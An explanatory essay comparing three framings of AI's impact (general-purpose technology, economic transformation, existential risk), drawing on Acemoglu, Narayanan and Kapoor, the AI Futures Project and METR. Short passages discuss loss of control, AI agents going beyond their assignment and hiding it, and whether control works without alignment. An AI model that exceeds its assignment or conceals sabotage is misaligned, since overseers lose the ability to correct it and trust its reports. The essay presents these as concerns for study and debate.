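# Existential risk, economic transformation or general-purpose technology: how to frame the impact of AI

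## The three framings and what each one claims

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have described its likely impact in three main ways. Some class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Some expect an economic transformation, meaning a lasting break in the growth rate or in the role of human labour, beyond what earlier general-purpose technologies brought. Others see an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

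In late 2026, the dispute is mostly about what will follow from the visible improvement in AI systems. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in capabilities is under way but think economic growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, has suggested that AI could bring annual growth of 10 to 15 percent. A Korea Times column, *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), dismisses such figures as an illusion and divides the debate between "fantasists" and "doomsters". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that people may lose control of self-improving systems, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that a member of Congress responded by calling for a pause in advanced development. In *We're all going to die,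 but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball regards the destruction of humanity as a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

### How a framing steers a forecast

A framing is a claim about what kind of thing AI is. Anyone who accepts a framing also accepts a set of past cases to compare AI with, which forecasters call a reference class. Much of the forecast depends on this set, because it provides the starting probability before anyone looks at the particulars of AI.

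Liang Jie (梁捷, 2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (roughly, "Who wants a taste of mass unemployment?"), recalls a podcast from early 2023 on which an expert offered three comparisons for AI. If AI is like the smartphone, it will change daily life but leave the long-run growth rate unchanged. If it is like the steam engine, growth will rise to a higher rate, and each generation will live better than the one before. If it is like fire, it will change what human beings are. Each forecast comes from the choice of comparison rather than from any fact about neural networks.

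That may explain why the argument has persuaded so few people. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) starts from a chart by the economist Tom Cunningham comparing the growth forecasts of AI insiders and economists, and suggests that they may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. A framing also affects which new facts count as evidence. When OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to the view that AI is an ordinary technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who had argued for that view, told them in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they might not have understood it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so one weak product release had no bearing on their view.

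The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, traces the most urgent disputes over AI policy to a disagreement about whether AI is "normal". He takes the word from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, and describes precedents for much of what alarms people about AI. Railways, Standard Oil and AT&T produced bubbles or monopolies that called for government intervention. The combustion engine displaced farm workers. Coal mining and meatpacking were dangerous until regulation made them safer, and the contest between viruses and antivirus software reached a balance without much destruction. Thompson grants that the evidence as of May 2026 largely fitted the view that AI is normal. Three and a half years after ChatGPT, growth was average, unemployment was under 5 percent, and employment and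 wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable.

Thompson then asks what happens if the essay is wrong. Those who disagree with it expect recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60 percent. Thompson remarks that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets. If AI can transform itself in a comparable way, railways and coal mines are the wrong precedents, and the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage in power as well as wealth. The world also survived every one of the precedents he lists, which limits what anyone can infer from them about a danger it might not survive. Thompson does not raise this weakness in the public part of his essay.

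Thompson's question combines two issues, because "normal" covers both how fast AI spreads and whether people can keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. The economist Daron Acemoglu divides the subject differently. In Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he asks whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", which roughly means impressive capability without the general, well-adapted judgement that people ordinarily call intelligence. He writes that the dangers to watch for and the regulations to adopt depend on the answer.

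### What each framing claims

To call AI a general-purpose technology is to make a claim about its kind and, usually, a claim about its pace. On kind, Andrew McAfee of MIT uses three marks, which Stackpole, in *The impact of generative AI as a general-purpose technology*, summarises:

- rapid improvement (GPT-3.5 beat about 10 percent of human candidates on the US bar exam in 2022, and GPT-4 beat 90 percent the next year)
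- pervasiveness (28 percent of 14,000 people in a 2023 survey already used generative AI at work)
- complementary innovations, meaning the new products and processes that others build around the technology

People who call AI a general-purpose technology usually say its effects will take decades, because firms have to reorganise before they benefit. McAfee agrees that AI is a general-purpose technology but expects quicker results than electricity gave, because people already have the internet-connected devices that generative AI needs and anyone can use it in plain language. Narayanan and Kapoor hold to the slow timetable and add that people can and should stay in control of AI. They reserve the name "normal technology" for the view that combines all these claims. None of them expects small effects from AI, which they put in the same category as electricity.

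The economic transformation framing makes a claim about the size of AI's effect on the economy, so it needs a number. Growth rates can be conveniently compared by how long output takes to double, which is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years at a yearly growth rate of *g*. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the US economy up to 2030. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) gives the growth rate for each path alongside historical cases. The last two rows of the table are forecasts that Moll and Imas collect from AI insiders.

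| Scenario or forecast | Growth per year | Years for output to double | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (Korinek and colleagues) | 2.4% | 29 | about the recent US rate |
| Substantial (Korinek and colleagues) | 5.4% | 13 | US in the late 1990s, as broadband spread |
| Extreme (Korinek and colleagues) | 15.4% | 5 | China's quarter-century of rapid growth |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 30% | 2.6 | none |
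| Sholto Douglas | 100% | 1 | none |

The comparison with China is generous, since official Chinese growth averaged closer to 10 percent than 15. The modest path fits the general-purpose technology framing, and the extreme path is plainly a transformation. The substantial path would count as one only if it lasted. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 percent is a reasonable baseline and call it "already massive", so two people can agree on a number and still disagree about what to call it. Growth is also only half of the definition. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI takes over nearly half of present-day cognitive work by 2030, labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 45, and close to a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed. A country's labour market could change this much while its growth rate stayed unremarkable.

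Existential risk is a claim about the worst outcomes and how probable they are. The probability matters because nearly any technology could figure in some story of extinction. The mechanism that proponents stress most is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. The best-known expression of the concern is a 2023 statement by researchers and company heads that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they describe the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. The median and the worst case are different parts of the same distribution, so it is harder to show that the two views conflict than the tone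 of the debate suggests.

### One firm, three observers

A firm of 200 programmers might hand most of its software work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

An observer who thinks of AI as a general-purpose technology would watch how the organisation uses the agents, including how many working hours they actually fill and whether managers have rebuilt testing, code review and hiring around them or just added them to the old routine. This observer would not be surprised by a disappointing first year, because electrification brought gains to factories only after owners had redesigned the whole layout around production lines, decades after the first power stations.

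Someone who expects an economic transformation would look at the firm's output per employee, its wages as a share of revenue, and what happened to the programmers who left. They would then check whether law firms and insurers show the same pattern, because one firm's savings do not change a national growth rate. It would matter a great deal if the software work were itself AI research, since the agents would be helping to build their successors.

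A person worried about existential risk would care about what permissions the agents hold, whether any employee still understands the code well enough to notice sabotage, and whether the agents have ever gone beyond their assignment and concealed it. That person could ignore the financial accounts, since one such incident would outweigh several good quarters.

Anthropic comes close to being this firm. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research there, and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and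 that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. It also says that staff who use the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

The first observer would point to the gap between 12 and 1.9 as a sign of how much individual productivity is lost before it produces results. That comparison is suggestive at best, because the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews and the two figures measure different things. The second would point out that AI's contribution is growing and that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. The third would note that people still direct the work, and that METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. The evidence is difficult for all three to use because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative.

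### Narratives about generative AI

Academic researchers have sorted the same debate in another way. Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Abraham Bernstein, Steffen Staab and Anita Gohdes, in "We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2024), distinguish four narratives. An account from Gohdes's own university, the Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), describes them as follows:

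- the existential risk narrative, on which future systems could escape human control, with consequences as bad as human extinction
- the effective accelerationist narrative, which favours rapid development because the benefits of solving global problems outweigh risks that its supporters consider minimal
- the narrative of real, immediate societal risks, which puts deepfakes, environmental costs and unequal access ahead of speculative long-term dangers
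- the balanced risks narrative, which calls for integrated governance of existential and immediate risks together

Gilardi and his colleagues also found that news articles about AI surged in 2023 and that 46 percent of those on generative AI were negative. A later paper, *The Stories We Govern By*, uses manifesto-style texts to identify three groups: existential risk proponents, accelerationists, and critical scholars who emphasize present harms rooted in inequality.

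Only the existential risk narrative closely matches one of the three framings. Accelerationists often expect an economic transformation, but they are defined by their attitude to risk, and an economist can forecast 15 percent growth and fear it. The general-purpose technology framing has no counterpart in either list, because the lists sort people by which dangers they want society to attend to, and comparing AI with electricity does not settle that. Gilardi and his colleagues warn that narratives may serve commercial, political or other interests and can skew research and policy. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) has since tested one such worry in survey experiments. Interests help explain why a narrative spreads, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it is true, so a framing has to be tested separately.

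### Two tests

A framing is reasonable if its central possibility is credible and serious enough to shape decisions. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* by Δ*p*. On a simple expected-value view, the precaution is worth taking when Δ*p* × *L* > *C*, so a very large loss can justify action on a small probability. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes a *Nature* editorial against talk of an AI doomsday, summarises this rule. The rule alone could justify almost any precaution, because anyone can imagine a loss large enough to outweigh the other terms. The possibility must therefore also be credible, which means that someone can describe how the outcome would come about in steps that the evidence does not rule out. Critics object most strongly on this point. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from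 AI and found a fragmented discourse whose bold claims were often unsubstantiated. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) is sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, but he knows of no conclusive argument against it and thinks the possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

A framing is best supported for forecasting if its checkable predictions come true more often than its rivals'. A checkable prediction has a date, a threshold and a measure that both sides accept, and many claims about AI lack at least one of these. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would know, even afterwards, whether anyone had built artificial general intelligence. The subject of a prediction also matters. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave a 2.3 percent chance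 that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Williams notes that one did so in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence soon, wrote a scenario in 2021 that described the technology of the following years with what Narayanan and Kapoor call eerie accuracy. They also report that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong in direction, so a good record on capabilities does not carry over to the economy.

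A framing can pass one test and fail another. Insuring a house against fire is reasonable even though the house probably won't burn down. The expert's smartphone comparison has so far fit Chinese growth well, which Liang gives as 5.2 percent in 2023 and 5.0 percent in both 2024 and 2025. But the possibility it focuses on, that the growth rate won't change, gives a government little reason to act differently.

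Rare events widen the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. If no catastrophe happens by then, the odds in favour of the first group's view change by a factor of only 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. If the two groups instead gave probabilities of 80 percent and 1 percent to double-digit growth by 2035, and that growth failed to appear, the odds in favour of the more confident group's view would change by a factor of 0.20/0.99, a fall of about four-fifths. Ten years without either event would thus count heavily against a confident forecast of transformation but only slightly against a 10 percent estimate of catastrophe. And if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to check the forecast. Checkable predictions about existential risk therefore have to concern the steps that would come before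 a catastrophe, such as AI systems pursuing aims their developers never intended and people trying and failing to stop them.

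## The case for AI as a general-purpose technology

In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the three criteria for a general-purpose technology: wide use, continuing improvement and follow-on invention. Electricity and computers meet all three, but most commercially successful products do not.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain why these properties matter for growth by comparing the light bulb, the electric dynamo and the microscope. Once cheap bulbs existed, workplaces installed them, people saw better and had fewer accidents, and output per hour rose. Bulbs stopped adding to growth when every workplace had them. If bulbs made workers 5 percent more productive and took ten years to spread, productivity growth would be about half a percentage point higher during those years. It would then return to its old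 rate, though workers would stay 5 percent more productive.

The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, led to many such gains. Manufacturers rearranged their factories, and cheap, reliable power let firms make hydrogen by electrolysis and recycle steel in electric arc furnaces. Each invention took time to spread, and these periods overlapped, so growth stayed higher for much longer than it would have after a single invention. The microscope made research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues call such a tool an "invention of a method of invention", and it can raise growth for as long as it keeps research more productive.

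### How well generative AI meets the criteria

The evidence for continuing improvement is the clearest. A developer who gets a better model by spending ten times as much on computing has not necessarily raised productivity, so Baily and colleagues look for gains with inputs held constant and find many. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. The price of computing on Nvidia's graphics chips fell from $1,163 per teraflop (a trillion calculations a second) in 2007 to $20 in 2024.

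Follow-on invention is somewhat harder to establish. Companies have built chat interfaces, coding assistants and software that connects AI models to robots, and product designers can set up a system that generates many workable designs instead of drawing each one. But one example that Baily and colleagues give, a JP Morgan Chase contract-review program that the bank credited with saving 360,000 hours of work, dates from 2017, before generative AI reached the market.

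Widespread use was the hardest criterion for AI to meet when Baily and colleagues wrote in mid-2025. Surveys put the share of firms using AI between 9 and 72 percent, depending on which firms and uses they counted, and examples of profitable large-scale use were rare. Baily and colleagues still call the overall case "compelling". Their verdict is partly a forecast, because no general-purpose technology is widely used at first; few factories ran on electricity in 1890, for example.

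The case that AI resembles the microscope was weaker. Scientists sent Anthropic's model Claude about seven times as many requests as their share of employment would predict, but tasks directly related to scientific discovery made up only 0.9 percent of all requests. Early versions of the paper also cited a study that seemed to show generative AI greatly speeding up the discovery of new materials, but Baily and colleagues dropped it after its author's institution questioned whether it was true. A research agent from the company Sakana could write a paper for as little as $15, but independent testers found that 42 percent of its experiments failed because of coding errors. The systems they tested were much weaker than today's. METR's more recent assessment of Anthropic is better evidence that AI speeds up research, though only for research on AI.

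### Why electricity took forty years

Electric motors appeared in the 1880s, but the main productivity gains in factories did not come until the 1920s. Narayanan and Kapoor use this delay as the central historical analogy in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The economic historian Paul David had explained the causes of the delay in a well-known 1990 article.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners had to put machines where the belts could reach them, often on several floors, regardless of the order of the work. Many owners at first replaced only the steam engine with electricity. Baily and colleagues point out that even this saved energy, because wires usually waste less than belts. The larger gain came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order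 of the work, in lighter buildings on a single floor, and one machine could stop without affecting the rest.

To get that gain, an owner had to pay for a new building, retrain the workforce and scrap working equipment. Many owners waited until the old plant wore out. Engineers and managers also had to work out how to design a factory when power could go anywhere, and that knowledge took years to spread between firms.

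Office procedures can limit the gains from AI, much as belts and shafts limited the gains from electric motors in factories. If an AI system drafts an insurance decision in a minute instead of an hour, but every file still waits three days for a manager's signature, the customer will hardly notice the difference. The insurer gains a lot only if it decides that some claims need no signature, which changes people's jobs, the firm's liability and possibly the law. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that they repeatedly find AI speeding up steps that were not bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made them fast. They add that competition can absorb the gains in fields such as law. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, neither is better off.

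Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, uses this history to predict that AI will take decades to noticeably affect economic growth or the share of people in work. In his Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands for general-purpose technology, he says that people can see this without following the technical details. Steam, electricity and personal computers all required firms to reorganise and to invest in things that complemented the new technology. He also counts four cycles since 1900 in which enthusiasm for automation rose and fell with the stock market, with peaks around 1929, 1973 and 2000 and another due soon. He admits that he fell for the hype of the 1980s.

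Hanson's rule is a reasonable starting point, but it rests on a handful of cases, and the end of the fourth cycle is still a prediction. Its most important assumption is that people will have to do about as much to make AI useful as they did with earlier technologies. McAfee disputes this, expecting quicker results because AI is available over the internet and people can use it in plain language. Hanson replies that earning money from AI takes much more than that, and that many who have tried have found it hard.

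Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between deployment, which gives people access to a capability, and diffusion, which happens when people use it in ways that change their work. OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after it released models that "think" before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. ChatGPT attracted 100 million users in about two months but apparently needed another year to reach 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, since people who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait until they could afford a computer. McAfee is therefore right about one of the delays that slowed electricity, because AI has largely skipped the equivalent of building power stations and laying wires. Firms still have to redesign their work,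 however.

### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

Daron Acemoglu has made the best-known attempt to put a number on the gains. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which appeared in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. According to this theorem, when an activity becomes slightly cheaper to carry out, productivity in the whole economy rises by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of output:

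rise in productivity ≈ share of tasks exposed × share of those profitable to automate × average cost saving

The calculation is easiest to follow for an economy with $100 of output.

1. About 20 percent of the work is exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do it or substantially speed it up. That is $20 of output. The figure comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated job tasks by what language models could do with them.
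2. Businesses will find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of the exposed work within ten years, which leaves $4.60. This figure comes from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues.
3. Experiments with writers and customer service staff suggest that AI cuts the labour cost of a task by about 27 percent. Labour is only a little over half of the total cost, so the average overall saving is about 14.4 percent. Applied to $4.60, it comes to 66 cents.

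Total factor productivity would therefore be 0.66 percent higher after ten years, which is less than 0.07 percent a year. The April 2024 draft gave 0.71 percent, which corresponds to an average saving of 15.4 percent instead of 14.4 if the other two inputs are unchanged. Acemoglu suspects that even these figures are too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and check. Much other work depends on context and has no objective measure of success. Allowing for this lowered the draft's estimate to less than 0.55 percent.

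The table shows how the result changes with each input. The rows after the first two use invented values.

| Case | Tasks exposed | Profitable share | Average saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published version | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| April 2024 draft | 20% | 23% | 15.4% | 0.71% |
| Twice as many tasks exposed | 40% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Savings twice as large | 20% | 23% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
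| All exposed tasks profitable | 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| All three much higher | 60% | 60% | 29% | 10.4% |

Doubling any one input doubles the result, so the input most likely to be far off matters most. That is probably the profitable share, which depends on the rapidly falling price of AI. Svanberg and colleagues also studied computer vision (systems that interpret images), where a firm often has to pay for a custom system before it can automate a task. A language model needs less preparation for many office tasks. The exposed share is uncertain too, because it depends on how researchers define exposure and how capable AI was at the time. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a whole job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

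The formula also makes it hard to get a large gain from doing existing work more cheaply. Even if firms automated every exposed task, the gain would be under 3 percent over a decade. For annual growth to rise by about one percentage point, at least two of the three inputs would have to be far higher than Acemoglu's, as in the last row.

In his Marginal Revolution blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that Acemoglu's figure is much too low. He calls a gain of 0.71 percentage points plausible but notes that Acemoglu means 0.71 percent over the whole decade, or about 0.07 percent a year. Cowen objects that the calculation leaves out new products. If AI helped a laboratory find a drug for an untreatable disease, no existing task would become cheaper, so the drug would add nothing to Acemoglu's total. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective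 Altruism Forum, objects more broadly that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects as a whole but immediately sets aside the channels through which the largest effects would come.

Acemoglu does discuss new tasks, and he warns that some, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online, may do more harm than good. His warning is a good reason not to count every new product as a benefit, but a weak reason to expect the benefits and harms to cancel out. In Baily and colleagues' terms, Acemoglu has estimated AI's effect as if it were a light bulb. If AI is a general-purpose technology, the eventual gain should be more than 0.66 percent, but if it follows electricity's timetable, most of the extra gain would come after his ten-year period.

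### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor turn this economic history into a general account of AI, including its dangers. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes current AI, predicts its foreseeable future and recommends how to treat it. The prediction depends on separating the stages between a research result and a change in society. Invention means new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation means products that use those methods. Diffusion follows as people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion.

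Different constraints limit the speed of each stage. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but developers needed more than two decades because they had to show that the cars were safe enough before putting more of them on the road. Narayanan writes in slides for the World Bank that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Some of the most valuable knowledge requires experiments on people, as in drug trials or economic policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that societies will and should limit how fast such experiments expand.

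AI spreads most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, AI use in such areas is decades behind what is technically possible. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 applications in which organisations predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for instance in criminal justice and insurance. Most still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. A failure in medicine shows why caution makes sense. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

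The same chain of stages explains why Narayanan and Kapoor are relatively calm about safety. AI can help or harm people only once somebody uses it, so governments, firms and individuals have many chances to intervene after a developer builds a powerful model. They doubt that developers can make a model that nobody can misuse. A persuasive email might be meant for a sales campaign or a fraud, and the model writing it usually lacks the context to distinguish them. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect people from fraud even if a model helped write the email. For AI systems that act on their own, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, monitoring and the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. In September 2025 they wrote that people could control AI without first aligning it, or making it share human aims, and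 that this did not "even seem particularly hard".

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. In their view, intelligence is not a single scale on which machines could rise as far above humans as humans are above mice. They think the important thing is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always increased with tools. They see AI as another tool, so advances in AI also make people more capable. They therefore predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

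They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They oppose policies that would confine advanced AI to a few organisations, because concentration would make society more fragile if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They prefer to build resilience, society's ability to cope with surprises of any kind.

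Their September 2025 clarification makes the thesis broader and harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor say its core is the long causal chain between capability and impact, and that many readers find this almost tautological. A near-tautology cannot be a strong forecast, so the claims that could turn out wrong are the ones built on it, namely that transformative effects will take decades and that control will be fairly easy. The clarification also discusses recursive self-improvement, which the essay had barely mentioned. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think it would lead to superintelligence, because an AI system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement. They are developing the argument into a book, which they planned to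 finish in late 2026.

Some critics accept much of this but still reject the label "normal technology". oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees that diffusion is slow in areas where safety matters but thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI will change. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Narayanan to expect gradual progress over a few decades towards systems that could replace people in much of their work. When machines took over from muscles, people could still work with their brains, and the post asks what would be left for them if machines took over that work too. Even if such a change were as gradual as those brought by normal technologies, it would differ from them in most other ways.

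### The AI Futures Project's objections

The fullest reply to the essay is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The reply disputes six claims it attributes to the essay: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control is enough without alignment, that society can give speculative risks a low priority, and that society need not prepare for distant risks. All six objections rest on the group's expectation, as of 2025, that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years.

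The group accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of judging the speed of adoption only by the most cautious institutions. While hospitals were struggling with sepsis software, doctors began consulting ChatGPT without asking permission. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for mundane tasks such as transcribing notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. The gap between 76 and 12 percent shows how much a survey's wording affects its results.

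The two sides also disagree about who has to adopt AI before it changes the world. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on adoption across the whole economy. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the important users are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so they could automate their research while most law firms were still negotiating licences. METR's findings at Anthropic fit this part of the scenario well, but they do not show that a company with very capable AI could then overcome obstacles elsewhere. The AI Futures Project expects it to do so partly by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap in an argument about how quickly AI will spread and whether people can control it.

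The group responds to the example of self-driving cars by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If people need so little practice, the two decades reflect how inefficiently current AI learns, and a better system might need far less data. This weakens the claim that AI has a fixed speed limit, although teenagers have already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. The argument also does not apply to every example in the essay. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, however quickly an AI system learns from the results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to be gradual, and the group agrees but says that gradual change can still be very fast, just as Mount Everest is steep without any sudden jumps in height.

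The group defends the idea of superintelligence by borrowing from a humorous 2017 paper that "proves" no machine could be larger than a human being. Like intelligence, size has no single definition. A long, thin snake might be larger or smaller than a person depending on the measure, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger than both. The group grants that forecasting may be close to its limit, but sees no reason to think that progress has now stopped. Pundits were the best forecasters of the 1980s, but superforecasters overtook them, and weighted averages of many forecasts then overtook the superforecasters.

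Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never treated human ability as fixed. People will have better tools, including AI, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use those tools. This reply works only as long as people with AI do better than AI alone. In chess, a human partner now adds almost nothing to a strong program. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens says that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. The persuasion prediction will be hard to settle because it concerns getting people to act against their own interests, and an experiment that tried to do this would be hard to justify.

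On safety, the AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is about as capable as people. But it objects that ordinary computer security relies on knowing which people and systems you can trust. An email filter may miss a fraud, for example, but it won't deliberately help the fraudster. Intelligence agencies cannot assume that their staff are loyal, so they put great effort into vetting them as well as securing their systems. The group thinks that very capable AI would put everyone in this position. Whether it is right depends on how capable AI systems become and whether they pursue aims of their own. The group accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards may be enough indefinitely if AI systems remain tools.

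The group also rejects the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish nuclear war from the asteroid because further study is unlikely to settle whether a nuclear war will happen. But forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of one before 2050 below 16 percent and another quarter put it above 40 percent. The group compares AI to Covid in early March 2020, when some observers extrapolated the growth in cases and others trusted that the world rarely changes so fast. It admits that other scares, such as the panic over Halley's comet in 1910, came to nothing. It advises acting on the best available estimate and not treating great uncertainty as safety. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any such estimate for AI has a sound basis, since forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work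 from.

The remaining dispute is about when to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor compare their position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have planned for an industrial society but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They have not said when the period they describe will end. The AI Futures Project guesses from the analogy that they have 50 to 100 years in mind and argues that even this would not justify waiting, because societies already regret acting late on climate change and antibiotic resistance. The two groups agree on transparency rules, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and in 2025 they began drafting a joint statement. They disagree about measures that would do a lot of harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow its development.

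## The case for economic transformation

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers released a four-sentence statement about the economic effects of AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They see risks, including large-scale job losses, and opportunities, including big gains in living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects now and to build institutions that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

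The lab counted 16 Nobel laureates among the first signatories. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that two days later the list was approaching 2,000 names, including Paul Krugman from the political left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the right. Some signatories have a stake in the matter, including OpenAI's finance chief and a co-founder of Anthropic. BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026) notes that Korinek joined Anthropic's economic research team in March. Daron Acemoglu also signed, although he estimates that AI will add less than 1 percent to productivity in a decade. He wants developers to stop trying to build systems that displace people.

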